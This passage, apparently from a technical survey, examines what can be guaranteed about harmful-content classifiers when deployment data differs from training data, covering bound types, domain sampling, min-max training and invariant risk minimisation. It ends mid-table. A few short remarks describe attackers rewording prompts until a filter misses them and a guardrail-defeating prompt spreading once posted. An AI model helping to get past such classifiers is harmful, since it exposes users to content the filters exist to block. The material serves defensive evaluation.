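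Without target data, a developer can assume that the new domain lies within some distance of the old ones. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, use the Wasserstein distance. If a distribution is a heap of earth, this is the least average distance that the earth has to travel to take the shape of another heap. Here the travel is between the numerical features that a model computes from its inputs. Their bound is

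target risk ≤ weighted average of the source risks + L × W,

where W is the distance from the target to a mixture of the sources with the same weights, and L limits how much the loss can change per unit of distance. The bound holds for any choice of weights, so the developer can use the mixture closest to the target.

If the new domain is exactly a mixture of old ones, W is zero. Suppose a classifier has a risk of 1% on customer-service chats and 4% on coding questions. On a product whose traffic is 70% customer-service chats and 30% coding questions, its risk is 1.9%. The assumption is hard to satisfy only when the product's traffic includes something new. With an average source risk of 2%, an L of 0.5 and a W of 0.2, the bound rises to 12%.

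In the malware example, the questions are identical in worlds A and B, so a distance based only on the questions would be the same in both, and a small distance couldn't limit the error in both worlds. For the bound to hold, the distance has to count a changed label as a move. A developer who assumes that W is small is therefore also assuming something about the missing labels.

The bound applies to losses that change gradually, but a classifier's error jumps at its threshold. A tiny change to a harmful prompt that scores just above the threshold can turn it into a miss, which raises the error from 0 to 1, so no finite L can limit how fast the error changes. An operator therefore has to work out separately what the bound implies for misses and false positives.

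Yeom and colleagues also give a version of the bound that separates changes in how common each class is from changes within each class. If the share of harmful inputs rises from 1% to 5%, and the classifier has a miss rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%, the change in proportions adds at most 0.44 percentage points to the risk. The bound weights the change within each class by how common that class is in the target. If 1 input in 10,000 is harmful, even a drastic change in what harmful inputs look like barely affects the bound.

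The paper connects the bound to training by replacing the Wasserstein distance with three terms: a loss that measures how well the features of different domains line up, the spread of the features within the source domains, and the diameter of the feature space, which is the greatest distance between any two points in it. But the Wasserstein distance can never exceed the diameter, so the diameter alone is a valid limit, and adding the other two can only loosen it. The method may still improve accuracy, and the paper reports state-of-the-art benchmark results, but this version of the bound doesn't explain why it would.

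Nobody can measure W before launch. A developer can measure how far each existing domain lies from a mixture of the others and assume that the next one will be no further away. This assumption is reasonable only if the next domain arises in the same way as the old ones. After launch, an operator can use unlabelled traffic to estimate how far the features have moved, but needs labelled examples to find out whether the labels have moved too.

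### Assuming a causal diagram

Sometimes an expert knows which parts of the process behind the data can change. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) turns this knowledge into an upper bound on risk in the target setting. The expert draws a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it influences, and marks every variable whose mechanism might differ between a source and the target. A computer then searches the causal models that fit both the diagram and the source data for the highest target risk, which is the bound.

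The search is small when there is one yes-or-no input and one yes-or-no label. The label can follow four rules: always yes, always no, the same as the input, or the opposite. Eight probabilities, one for each combination of input value and rule, describe a domain completely. If the diagram marks only the input as changeable, the four rules must be as common in the target as in the source, and the search varies everything else. For larger problems, the paper uses neural networks and gradient-based optimisation. If that search does not reach the true maximum, the stated bound is too low.

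An example in the paper shows why the diagram matters. The label depends on ten causes and some hidden noise. A signal, W, predicts the noise almost perfectly in both source domains but no better than chance in the target. Another variable, Z, is caused by the label through a mechanism that is the same in every domain.

| Classifier uses | Error, source 1 | Error, source 2 | Error, target |
|---|---|---|---|
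| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

A developer who chose the classifier with the lowest source error would pick the one that fails. An expert who knew that W's mechanism could change would have seen the risk without any target data. In a safety dataset, W might be the writing style of the language model that produced the harmful examples. The example also counts against relying only on the causes of a label, since the classifier that uses Z does much better than the one that uses only the causes.

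This is hard to apply to free text because someone would have to name the relevant variables (perhaps the user's intent, topic, language and platform) and record their values for every example. The paper also assumes that every combination of values has some chance of occurring in every domain. The malware example violates this assumption because the old traffic contains no malware questions.

A security specialist or a linguist could check part of a diagram by comparing the source domains. If the diagram treats a mechanism as the same in two sources but the data shows a clear difference, the diagram is wrong. However, no source data can show that the mechanism will stay the same in the target domain, and that assumption is particularly weak when attackers can change how they express the same intent.

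### Assuming that the truth is no worse than a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg use unlabelled target data, so their method applies only after some inputs from the new setting have arrived. They start from a simple identity. A classifier's error on a domain is the rate at which it disagrees with the true labels there, so

target error = source error + (disagreement with the truth on the target − disagreement with the truth on the source).

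The part in brackets is unknown, because the target has no labels. They therefore train a second classifier, a critic, to agree with the deployed classifier on source inputs and to disagree with it as much as possible on target inputs. The gap between the critic's two disagreement rates is the disagreement discrepancy. The assumption is that the truth doesn't produce a larger gap than the critic does. With probability at least 1 − δ, the target error is then at most

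measured source error + measured discrepancy + √( (n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / 2nm ),

for n source and m target examples that played no part in training the critic.

Suppose a classifier has a source error of 2%, and the critic disagrees with it on 1% of source inputs and 13% of target inputs, a discrepancy of 12 percentage points. With 3,000 examples from each domain and 95% confidence, the sampling margin is 5 points, so the bound is 19%. Unlike the HΔH bound, this one concerns a single classifier and doesn't become useless just because the domains are easy to tell apart. It is large only if some simple rule fits the source and disagrees with the classifier on the target.

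The critics are linear classifiers that take as input either the deployed network's internal features or its output scores. Rosenfeld and Garg tested both on 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift. With output scores, the bound held for 98.9% of the shifts, and the predicted accuracy differed from the true accuracy by 15 percentage points on average. Four earlier estimators were closer, at 7 to 11 points on average, but they usually overestimated accuracy. Their predictions were valid lower bounds for only 12% to 30% of the shifts.

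The bound held for only 75% of shifts when the deployed network had learned features meant to make source and target data look alike. Such training makes it harder for any critic to find a large discrepancy, though the true discrepancy may still be large.

Later work made the bound tighter but less reliable. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, observed that where the two domains overlap, the critic has to agree and disagree with the classifier on similar inputs. They train another classifier to estimate where the overlap is and stop rewarding disagreement there. This requires the further assumption that, in the overlap, the classifier does no worse on the target than on the source. On a similar set of benchmarks, plus a dataset of online comments, the average gap between predicted and true accuracy fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points. However, the bound held for 93.4% of shifts, down from 98.9%, although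 both methods used a setting that should allow about 1% of failures.

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a problem in how both methods train the critic. Counting disagreements gives no gradient, so developers train on a smooth substitute. The paper proves that optimising these substitutes can fail to maximise the true discrepancy, even with unlimited data. Training with a substitute that lacks this flaw produced a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the scenarios tested. In those cases the older method had produced a weaker critic, so its limit on the error was too low.

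Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, assuming the true labelling function is no worse than the critic is equivalent to assuming the bound itself. An operator can therefore confirm this assumption for a new setting only by labelling target examples, which would also allow an ordinary test of the classifier. Without those labels, the evidence is the method's record on earlier shifts, which comes mostly from image data.

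That evidence is weaker still for safety classifiers, for two reasons. First, harmful inputs are rare. If 1 input in 10,000 is harmful, a critic that disagrees with the classifier on every harmful input raises the bound by only 0.01 percentage points. The operator can't run the method on harmful inputs alone, because nobody knows which of the unlabelled inputs are harmful. Second, Rosenfeld and Garg defend their assumption on the grounds that nobody chooses the target inputs or the true labels to defeat the classifier, and they note that a truly worst-case labelling would mean an accuracy of zero. But people who rewrite a harmful request until it passes are choosing inputs to defeat the classifier, and it misses all of the versions they end up with.

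### One failing prompt and the rate of failure

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published a different kind of impossibility result in *IEEE Security & Privacy*. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, he proved that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets the AI to disregard them. The argument builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a system with finitely many rules can prove. The claim can only apply to systems that let some prompts through, since no prompt could get past a filter that blocked them all.

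Vassilev's conclusion that a failing prompt exists doesn't establish how often a classifier fails. It holds whether the classifier fails on one prompt or on half of all prompts. It is also compatible with the guarantees for a fixed distribution, since a classifier with a miss rate below 0.1% can still fail on a vast number of prompts.

How often a classifier fails depends on which prompts people send. Suppose a service receives 10 million prompts a day, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of defeating the classifier. The operator can expect one prompt to get through every 100 days. If someone then posts that prompt on a forum, everyone who copies it will get through too, although the classifier and the set of prompts that defeat it have not changed.

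Help Net Security reports that the proof gives attackers no method for finding the prompt. Vassilev recommends that operators keep searching for failing prompts, update the guardrails after each discovery and prepare to limit the damage when one gets through. He aims for a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". Whether a system has reached that state depends on attackers' budgets and skill as well as on the classifier.

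## How many training settings are needed to promise something about the next one?

A developer with data from several settings can promise something about the next one if all of them, including the next, are drawn at random from the same pool. The reasoning behind an ordinary test score then applies to whole settings instead of single examples, so the sample size is the number of settings. The promise covers most settings in the pool but doesn't guarantee anything about a particular one.

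### Domains as a random sample

Blanchard, Lee and Scott introduced this assumption in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011). In the blood-cell problem, each patient is a domain. Training patients and future patients are drawn independently from the same meta-distribution, which is a probability distribution over domains. Each patient's labelled cells are then drawn from that patient's own distribution. The assumption does not limit how domains differ. The inputs, the labelling rule, or both can change from one domain to the next, as Li, Gouk and Hospedales point out in *Finding lost DG* (2022).

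The assumption changes the developer's promise to one about a product picked at random. Suppose criminals send the malware questions in one product out of ten, and defenders send them in the rest. A developer who samples 100 products will see about ten where criminals send the questions, and so learn roughly how common such products are. But if the developer already knows that the next product is a tool for analysing malware, that product is no longer a random pick, and a limit that holds for 95% of products may fail for it.

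Blanchard and colleagues also gave their classifier an unlabelled batch of inputs from the new domain to help it infer which labelling rule applies there. A follow-up, *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017), proved that the method's error approaches the best possible as the number of domains and the number of examples in each grow. The batch helps only if domains with different labelling rules also have different inputs, which is not the case in the malware example.

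### Seventeen domains without a failure

The simplest guarantee concerns a classifier that is already finished, threshold included. The developer draws 17 fresh domains independently from the meta-distribution, none of which played any part in training, and the classifier passes in all of them. A pass might mean a miss rate below 1%. If the classifier would fail in a share p of all domains, the chance of 17 passes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁷. As in the rule of three, the 95% upper limit is the p that makes this chance 5%:

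p = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) = 16.2%.

A classifier that succeeds on all 17 domains tested may still fail on up to about 16% of future domains. Getting this limit below 5% takes 59 domains without a failure, and getting it below 1% takes 299. If the classifier fails on one of the 17, the limit rises to 25%.

More examples from the same 17 domains don't change this. A developer could label a million prompts in each domain and know the 17 miss rates almost exactly, but the limit on the share of failing domains would still be 16%.

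A finite test can only estimate whether the miss rate in a domain is below 1%. The developer can avoid this by defining a pass as a test result, such as no misses on 300 harmful inputs. The calculation then gives an upper bound on the chance that a new domain, tested in the same way, would produce at least one miss.

Choosing between classifiers weakens the guarantee, as it does for an ordinary test score. With 100 candidates, the limit rises from 16% to 36%. Training selects from far more candidates, so a guarantee for a classifier trained on the sampled domains needs some measure of how varied the candidates are.

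### Average error over new domains

Much of the theory limits the average error over new domains. Li and colleagues do this with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the classifiers in a class can fit labels set by coin tosses. A class that fits random labels well can also fit accidents of the training domains. For n domains with m examples in each, and a loss between 0 and 1 that changes gradually with the classifier's output, their bound is

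average risk on new domains ≤ average training loss + 2R(mn) + 2R(n) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2mn ) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

Here R(mn) and R(n) are the complexity measured on all mn examples and on n examples, respectively. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the bound holds for every classifier in the class at once.

The terms that contain only n, the number of domains, dominate the bound. With 17 domains and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 108 percentage points, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate. Reducing that term to 5 points would take about 7,900 domains, however many examples each one contains.

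The bound is useful in practice even when its value is too large to mean anything. Because the terms in n add to the risk of overfitting, a developer should keep the model simpler for new domains than for familiar ones. Li and colleagues recommend choosing how much to limit the model's complexity by leaving out one whole domain at a time and testing on it, since testing on held-out examples from the training domains gives an optimistic estimate. Their experiments with linear models on DomainBed, a collection of image benchmarks, supported this advice.

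Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, object that such bounds treat domains as if they were ordinary data points. Their own bound takes account of how the domains lie relative to each other in the model's feature space. It contains an extra term that shrinks in proportion to

√( (C − 1) / (nK) ),

where K is a lower limit on the curvature of the feature space. C measures how far a domain can depart from the average of all domains, and would be 1 if they were all identical. If every input in some new product falls in a region that holds only 1% of average traffic, C is at least 100. Keeping the term at a given size then takes at least 99 times as many domains as it would with C = 2.

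The theorem also assumes covariate shift and a positive K. In tests on three image benchmarks, the generalisation gap was usually smaller when the feature space was more strongly curved or when there were more source domains. The gap is the error on the new domain minus the average training error, so it can be small even when the error on the new domain is high. The main comparisons used one to three real source domains, which is too few to show how the bound behaves as n grows.

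### A good average can hide failing domains

An average error of 25% across domains can mean that a classifier is perfect on three quarters of them and wrong about everything on the rest. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, use this example to argue for the stricter goal of a tolerable error on almost every domain. The stricter goal matters more for safety than for most uses of machine learning, because attackers can look for a product whose filter fails and switch to it.

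Li and colleagues show how to convert one kind of limit into the other. With probability at least 1 − κ, the risk on a new domain is at most

average risk + √( (1 − κ)/κ ) × standard deviation of the risk across domains.

If the average error is 2%, the standard deviation is 1 percentage point and κ = 5%, the limit for a new domain is 2% + 4.36 × 1% = 6.4%. But this standard deviation is for the whole meta-distribution, and a few domains with very high errors can account for most of it without appearing in a small sample. A developer who knows only the average can use Markov's inequality to show that at most 5% of domains have an error of 40% or more.

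### Training for the worst domain

Dwork, Hu and Shao directly address the share of domains where a classifier fails. They fix a tolerable error τ, say 30%, and a margin α, say 10 percentage points. Their guarantee comes from an assumption, a training rule and a counting argument.

1. The assumption is that some "universal" classifier in the class H has an error of at most τ − α, here 20%, on every domain. (Strictly it must be slightly lower, to allow for errors in measurement.) Nothing else has to connect the domains.
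2. The training rule is min-max. For each candidate, the developer estimates the error on each of the n training domains and notes the highest. The developer then keeps the candidate whose highest error is lowest. Since the universal classifier is among the candidates, the winner has an error below 20% on every training domain.
3. The counting argument limits bad luck. Suppose a candidate would exceed 30% on a share g of all domains. The chance that it stays below 20% on all n sampled ones is at most (1 − g)ⁿ. Many candidates could be lucky in this way, so the proof multiplies that chance by the number of different patterns of success and failure that candidates can produce.

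With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new domains on which the winner's error exceeds τ is then at most of order

(d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n.

For a single finished classifier, there are no other candidates to count, so only the second part, log(1/δ)/n, remains. With 17 domains and δ = 0.05, this is about 3/17, or 18%, close to the exact 16.2%.

The number d is the domain shattering dimension, which is the size of the largest set of domains that the class of classifiers shatters. A classifier succeeds on a domain if its error there is below τ − α, and fails if its error is above τ. The class shatters a set of domains if it contains a classifier for every combination of success and failure on them. For customer-service chat and coding, it must contain a classifier that succeeds on both, one that succeeds on chat and fails on coding, one that fails on chat and succeeds on coding, and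 one that fails on both. A developer then can't infer from a classifier's success on chat whether it will succeed on coding.

Ordinary training can choose the wrong classifier for this goal. Dwork, Hu and Shao compare a classifier with a 30% error rate on every domain and another with no errors on half the domains and a 50% error rate on the rest. Training on the pooled data selects the second, because its average error is 25% if inputs are spread evenly over the domains. Min-max training selects the first, because its error is no more than 30% on any domain. The choice depends on whether the operator cares about total errors or the error rate on each product.

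The universal-classifier assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose malware questions make up 40% of the traffic in two products, but are harmless in one and harmful in the other. A classifier that reads only the text has an error of at least 20% in at least one of them. If the pool contains both products, an operator can't set τ − α below 20%, however many domains are available.

Overall error is also a poor target when harm is rare, but the counting argument uses error only as a number assigned to each classifier and domain. It would work equally well with the larger of the miss rate and ten times the false positive rate, if d were redefined to match.

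### How large is d?

For a class with VC dimension v, d is at most of order v log(1/α), and some classes reach that size. Any class that can be learned from a finite sample of one domain can therefore also be learned from a finite number of domains, but that number may be very large. Linear probes on 4,096 activations have v = 4,097. If d were also 4,097, bringing d/n down to 5% would take about 82,000 domains, even without the logarithmic factor and the unstated constant.

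When domains resemble each other, d can be far smaller. Suppose every domain in the pool can be matched to one of twelve reference domains so that each acceptable classifier's errors on the two differ by at most α/2. Then d is at most 12. Checking this would require knowing every domain in the pool, and Dwork, Hu and Shao acknowledge that d is generally hard to compute. The bound therefore shows what the required number of domains depends on, but an operator generally can't use it to decide when to stop collecting them.

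No method can do much better in general. The paper proves a lower bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/n on the share of failing domains, which matches the upper bound up to the logarithmic factor. The lower bound applies to a slightly enlarged family of domains and a slightly stricter error limit (below 22.2% in the example with τ = 30% and α = 10 points).

The proof resembles the malware example. Most draws produce an easy domain on which every classifier in the class is right. Each remaining draw produces one of d rare domains, each of which comes in one of two versions with conflicting labels. A learner can't determine the version of a rare domain that was missing from its training data, so it has to train on about half of the rare domains before it can do well on most of them.

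### Training for a percentile

Min-max training uses only the worst domain in the sample. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose how cautious to be. If the developer picks the 90th percentile, training finds the classifier with the lowest risk limit that holds on 90% of domains. The 50th percentile corresponds to a typical domain and the 100th to the worst case.

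The method estimates the percentile from the training domains alone, by smoothing their risks into a continuous curve whose tail extends beyond the highest risk observed. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated percentile approaches the true one as the numbers of domains and examples grow, but say that a tight bound requires many domains. With 17 domains, there is a 42% chance that none lies in the worst 5% of the meta-distribution. The estimated 95th percentile then depends heavily on the tail shape the developer assumed.

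The method was tested on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs in which each camera is a domain, with 243 cameras used for training and 48 others for testing. The figures below are losses, not error rates, so they can exceed 1.

| Training aims at | Mean loss | 90th percentile | Worst test camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Worst training group | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
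| 90th percentile | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| 99th percentile | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Training to reduce a high percentile of the loss improved results for the worst cameras, as intended. Training for the worst group did worse than pooled training even on the worst test camera, although the theory favours a min-max rule. On a molecule dataset with 44,930 training domains, targeting the 99th percentile cut the worst loss from 16.04 to 7.16 and raised the average loss only from 0.051 to 0.053.

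Many benchmarks have too few domains for such a comparison. Eastwood and colleagues could report only averages on five DomainBed datasets, which have four or six domains each. Their method averaged 64.1% and pooled training 63.3%.

### When an adversary chooses the domains

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, let an adversary choose both the source domains and the new one, instead of drawing them from a pool. Their motivating case is a diagnostic tool that large hospitals train and rural hospitals use without data of their own. Nobody can promise a low error under these conditions, so the paper gives a relative guarantee.

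The learner starts with every classifier in the class and eliminates those whose error exceeds a limit b on any of the k source domains. The source data gives no reason to prefer one survivor to another on an unknown domain. The promise is that the learner's error on any new domain will be at most the worst survivor's error there, plus a small slack ε.

If the sources contain no malware questions, the classifiers that survive elimination can include one that flags all such questions and another that flags none. Whether or not malware questions should be flagged in the new domain, one of these classifiers is wrong about all of them. The learner may be equally wrong, so the promise guarantees nothing. If the sources instead contain many consistently labelled malware questions, elimination removes most of the disagreement among the classifiers, and the promise may then limit the error on a similar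 new domain.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu also calculate how much data this takes. Suppose some classifier has an error of at most a on every source, with a below b. Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of labelled examples needed in the worst case is

b/(b − a)² × k × (v + log(1/δ)).

A relaxed version allows classifiers to exceed the limit on up to a fraction γ of the sources. The factor k then becomes 1/γ, so the total number of examples needed no longer depends on the number of sources. The learner can draw small batches from randomly chosen sources and count how often each candidate classifier does badly, without studying every source closely. For linear probes on 4,096 activations, with a = 1%, b = 5%, 300 sources and 95% confidence, the strict formula gives about 38 million examples, and the relaxed one with γ = 10% gives about 1.3 million. Both figures leave out constants, so their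 ratio is more informative than the totals.

The relaxed version reduces only the number of labels needed, and because it keeps more classifiers, the worst one it keeps may be worse. When the sources are random draws from a meta-distribution, the number of domains still has to grow with the domain shattering dimension, and the limit on the share of failing domains rises by at least γ.

In the worst case, labelled examples from the new domain don't reduce the need for source data until there are about (v + log(1/δ))/ε² of them, which is enough to learn from the new domain alone. For the same probes and a slack of 5 percentage points, that is about 1.6 million examples.

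This result concerns training, and testing a finished classifier needs far less data. If the classifier catches all of 299 randomly sampled harmful inputs from a new product, its miss rate on such inputs is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. An operator with a small labelled sample from that product may therefore gain more by testing on it than by training on it.

### Are public safety datasets random draws?

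A developer might treat 17 public safety datasets as the 17 domains and claim that the classifier will fail in at most 16% of future deployments. The datasets and the deployments would have to be independent draws from one meta-distribution for that claim to hold.

The assumption that training and test domains are independent draws from the same meta-distribution is doubtful even for benchmarks built to study distribution shift. On iWildCam, Eastwood and colleagues' percentile method had a lower average loss than pooled training, although pooled training is designed to minimise average loss. One explanation they offer is that the assumption may not hold, since test domains in WILDS, the collection that includes iWildCam, tend to be harder.

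Safety datasets are far from a random sample of deployments. Researchers usually build them around a harm they want to study, in a language they can label, from text they can share. Such a dataset describes part of a deployment at best.

Datasets can also depend on each other, for example when one reuses prompts from another or when the same language model wrote both. If the 17 datasets fall into five families, and a classifier passes or fails each family as a whole, the effective number of domains is five and the limit is 45%.

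The direction of the remaining error is unclear. Researchers may favour hard cases, which would make the classifier look worse than it is in ordinary use. They may also leave out whole kinds of deployment. Even 299 datasets offer no evidence about an agent's tool calls if they all consist of chats.

An operator can make the assumption true by sampling deployments at random. Suppose a company serves 5,000 business customers and picks 59 of them by lottery. If its classifier passes the same test on traffic from all 59, the company can say with 95% confidence that the classifier would fail that test for at most 5% of current customers. Because the customers were picked by lottery, the calculation doesn't require assuming a meta-distribution. The 5% is a share of customers, so those customers could still receive most of the harmful requests. The limit also doesn't cover customers who join later,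 or existing ones whose users change their behaviour.

Labelling is the main cost. Testing for false positives on 6,000 harmless inputs from each of the 59 customers takes about 354,000 labels. Testing for misses on 300 harmful inputs from each customer takes far more, because if 1 input in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 3 million inputs per customer to find them, or 177 million in all. A large firm could afford the labels needed for the promise about false positives. The promise about misses would require a cheaper way to find harmful inputs that doesn't favour those the classifier already catches.

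## Can a classifier be trained to use only signals that hold in every setting?

Developers usually pool the data from all their training domains. Pooling hides which signals predict harm equally well in every domain and which work only in some. Several methods keep the domains separate and try to use only the signals that work equally well in all of them. In theory, some of these methods can provide guarantees for domains very unlike the training data. But the guarantees require conditions that safety datasets seldom meet, and in most benchmark tests these methods have done no better than ordinary training.

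### Content and formatting

Suppose a moderation classifier sees two signals in each prompt. One is whether the content resembles a harmful request. The other is the formatting, for example whether the prompt uses a long role-play template. Half of all prompts are harmful. Content agrees with the correct label 75% of the time in every setting. Formatting agrees with it 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, because the people who wrote the harmful prompts liked templates. After release, ordinary users start using templates and attackers stop, so formatting agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

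| Classifier uses | Accuracy, training domain 1 | Accuracy, training domain 2 | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Content | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training (ERM) produces a classifier that relies on formatting, which is right for 85% of the pooled training prompts. Giving the classifier access to both signals doesn't help, because when they conflict, formatting is right more often in both training domains. In use, this classifier misses 90% of harmful prompts and flags 90% of harmless ones.

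The percentages come from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which sets up the same problem with handwritten digits and calls it Colored MNIST. The digit's shape corresponds to content, and its colour, red or green, to formatting.

### Making the domains look alike

Domain-adversarial training, or DANN, which Ganin and colleagues introduced in 2016, looks for features whose distribution is the same in every domain. It trains three networks together. An extractor turns each input into features, a label classifier predicts harm from those features, and a discriminator guesses which domain they came from. The discriminator minimises its own guessing loss, while the other two minimise

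label loss − μ × guessing loss,

where μ sets how much weight alignment gets. If the discriminator can do no better than chance, the features are aligned. The motive is the bound with two unknown terms, in which aligned features make the divergence d zero. A developer with no data from the new domain can only align the training domains with each other.

DANN doesn't reliably solve the formatting problem. Half of the prompts in each training domain have the formatting associated with harm, so a discriminator can't use formatting alone to tell the domains apart. A representation that encodes only formatting is therefore perfectly aligned across domains, and it has a lower training error than one that encodes only content.

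Class-conditional alignment compares harmful prompts only with harmful prompts across domains, and harmless only with harmless. It rejects formatting as a signal because formatting marks 90% of harmful prompts in one domain and 80% in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that such matching could in principle solve Colored MNIST, but note that it fails if the distribution of the digits also changes. It would fail in moderation for the same reason if harmful prompts were mostly about malware in one product and mostly about self-harm in another. Both topics are real signs of harm, but alignment pushes the classifier to ignore them because their frequencies differ.

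### Making the best predictor the same

A method can require that, among prompts with a given feature value, the same share be harmful in every domain, instead of matching how often the feature appears. Content passes this test because in both training domains, 75% of prompts whose content looks harmful are harmful. Formatting fails because the corresponding shares are 90% and 80%. Using both signals also fails, because when both point to harm, 96% of prompts are harmful in one domain and 92% in the other.

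Invariant causal prediction, introduced by Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen in 2016, gives a causal reason to expect such features to keep working. In this framework, each variable comes from a mechanism whose inputs are its direct causes, and a new domain may change any mechanism except the one that produces the label. The label's relation to its direct causes therefore stays the same, while its relation to other variables can change.

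Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. When the variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y both rise from 10 to 20, the best coefficient for predicting Y from X₂ rises from 0.952 to 0.976, while the coefficient on X₁ stays at 1. The change is small, but it shows that X₂ is unreliable, and someone could later set X₂ to any value.

Invariant causal prediction tries subsets of variables, fits a regression in each domain, and looks for subsets whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every domain. With 30 variables, there are over a billion subsets. The method also needs a list of meaningful variables, which nobody has for free text.

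Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to learn the variables. A feature extractor Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. IRM chooses both so as to

minimise the sum over training domains e of Rₑ(w∘Φ),

subject to w being the best possible classifier on the features Φ in every training domain separately.

Here Rₑ is the risk on domain e. If the constraint holds, retraining w on any one domain while keeping the features fixed would not lower the risk on that domain. A feature extractor that ignores its input can also satisfy the constraint when every domain has the same share of harmful prompts, which is why the objective includes the risk. In the example, only that extractor and one that uses content satisfy the constraint, and the one that uses content has the lower risk.

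### The practical penalty

This problem is hard to solve, because checking the constraint means training a new classifier for every domain each time Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a shortcut called IRMv1. The extractor outputs a single score, w becomes a number that multiplies the score, and training fixes w at 1. The objective is

sum over e of [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) as w changes, at w = 1)² ].

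The slope is zero if scaling all the scores slightly up or down would not reduce the risk on that domain. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In the example, harmful is labelled +1 and harmless −1, and the loss is half the squared difference between score and label. The best pooled score from formatting is ±0.7, which is too small for the first domain, where ±0.8 is best, and too large for the second, where ±0.6 is best. The slopes of the loss in the two domains are −0.07 and +0.07, so the penalty is 0.0098λ. For content, the best score is ±0.5 in both domains, so the penalty is zero. Before the penalty, the total loss is 0.51 for formatting and 0.75 for content, so the content classifier has a lower penalised loss than this formatting classifier once λ exceeds about 25.

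On Colored MNIST, ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. IRMv1 reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in test. A network that saw only grey images, and so could not use colour, reached 73.5% and 73.0%.

That success depended partly on information a developer wouldn't have. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) report in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the IRM settings were chosen using results that included the test domain. When they drew settings at random instead, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training. But choosing among those runs by their results on the training domains would have selected a classifier with a higher test loss than one that scores every input zero.

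### More domains than unreliable features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out exactly when IRM succeeds in a simple setting. Each input mixes invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, with k environmental features, whose average within each class depends on the domain. In the linear case, the input is a linear mixture of the two, the learned features are linear functions of the input, and the developer has unlimited data from each of E training domains.

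- If E is greater than k, IRM recovers the best classifier that uses only invariant features, apart from degenerate cases.
- If E is at most k and the domains' averages are linearly independent, the IRM solution uses environmental features and can fail in a new domain.

A signal can pass the invariance test in every training domain and still fail in a new one. Suppose each prompt is scored on two formatting habits, numbered steps and lower-case text. Harmful prompts average 3 on steps and 1 on lower case in the first training domain, and 1 and 3 in the second. Harmless prompts have the same averages with a minus sign, and the scores are equally spread out in both domains. Each habit's average changes between domains, but their sum averages 4 for harmful prompts in both, so it passes the test. In a new domain where harmful prompts average −2 on each habit, the sum averages −4, which the classifier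 would take as a sign of harmlessness. A third training domain with averages of 2 and 1 would have revealed the problem, because the sum there averages 3.

With 17 training datasets, the theorem therefore allows at most 16 environmental features. If 100 of the 4,096 directions in a probe's activations vary with the source, the theorem requires at least 101 domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect environmental features to far outnumber the training domains in complex data. They also show that a classifier using only environmental features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower error than the best invariant classifier on many training domains.

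When the linear condition holds, the classifier's miss rate and false positive rate are the same in every domain, because the invariant features have the same distribution within each class everywhere. A developer could measure both rates once and apply the ordinary limits on them to any domain that fits the model of the data, without drawing domains at random from a pool. But nobody can count the environmental features in a set of prompts, and the guarantee also requires the model of the data to be correct.

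Nonlinear features have no comparable threshold. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct an extractor that outputs only invariant features for inputs close to the training domains and all features for other inputs. It nearly satisfies the practical penalty because very few training inputs fall in the second group. With 100 environmental features and one choice of their constants, a classifier using this extractor matches the ideal classifier on all but about 4 training inputs in a million. On a sufficiently distant domain, it behaves like an ordinarily trained classifier on nearly every input, and it can be wrong on more than 97% of inputs if the unreliable correlations reverse there.

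The theorem shows that this bad solution exists and scores well, but not that training will find it. Still, a developer couldn't tell the bad solution from the good one by looking at training results. The failure goes away if the training domains cover the whole range of possible domains, but then ordinary training should do just as well.

### When the wrong classifier passes the check

IRMv1 is a weaker test than the full constraint. Kamath and colleagues changed the percentages so that content agrees with the label 90% of the time, while formatting agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training settings and 10% of the time in use. Content is the stronger signal in training, and a classifier trained in the ordinary way mostly relies on it. A classifier trained using IRMv1 with a very large λ relies on formatting more than the ordinary classifier does.

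| Method | Score when content and formatting both point to harm | Score when only content does | Loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|
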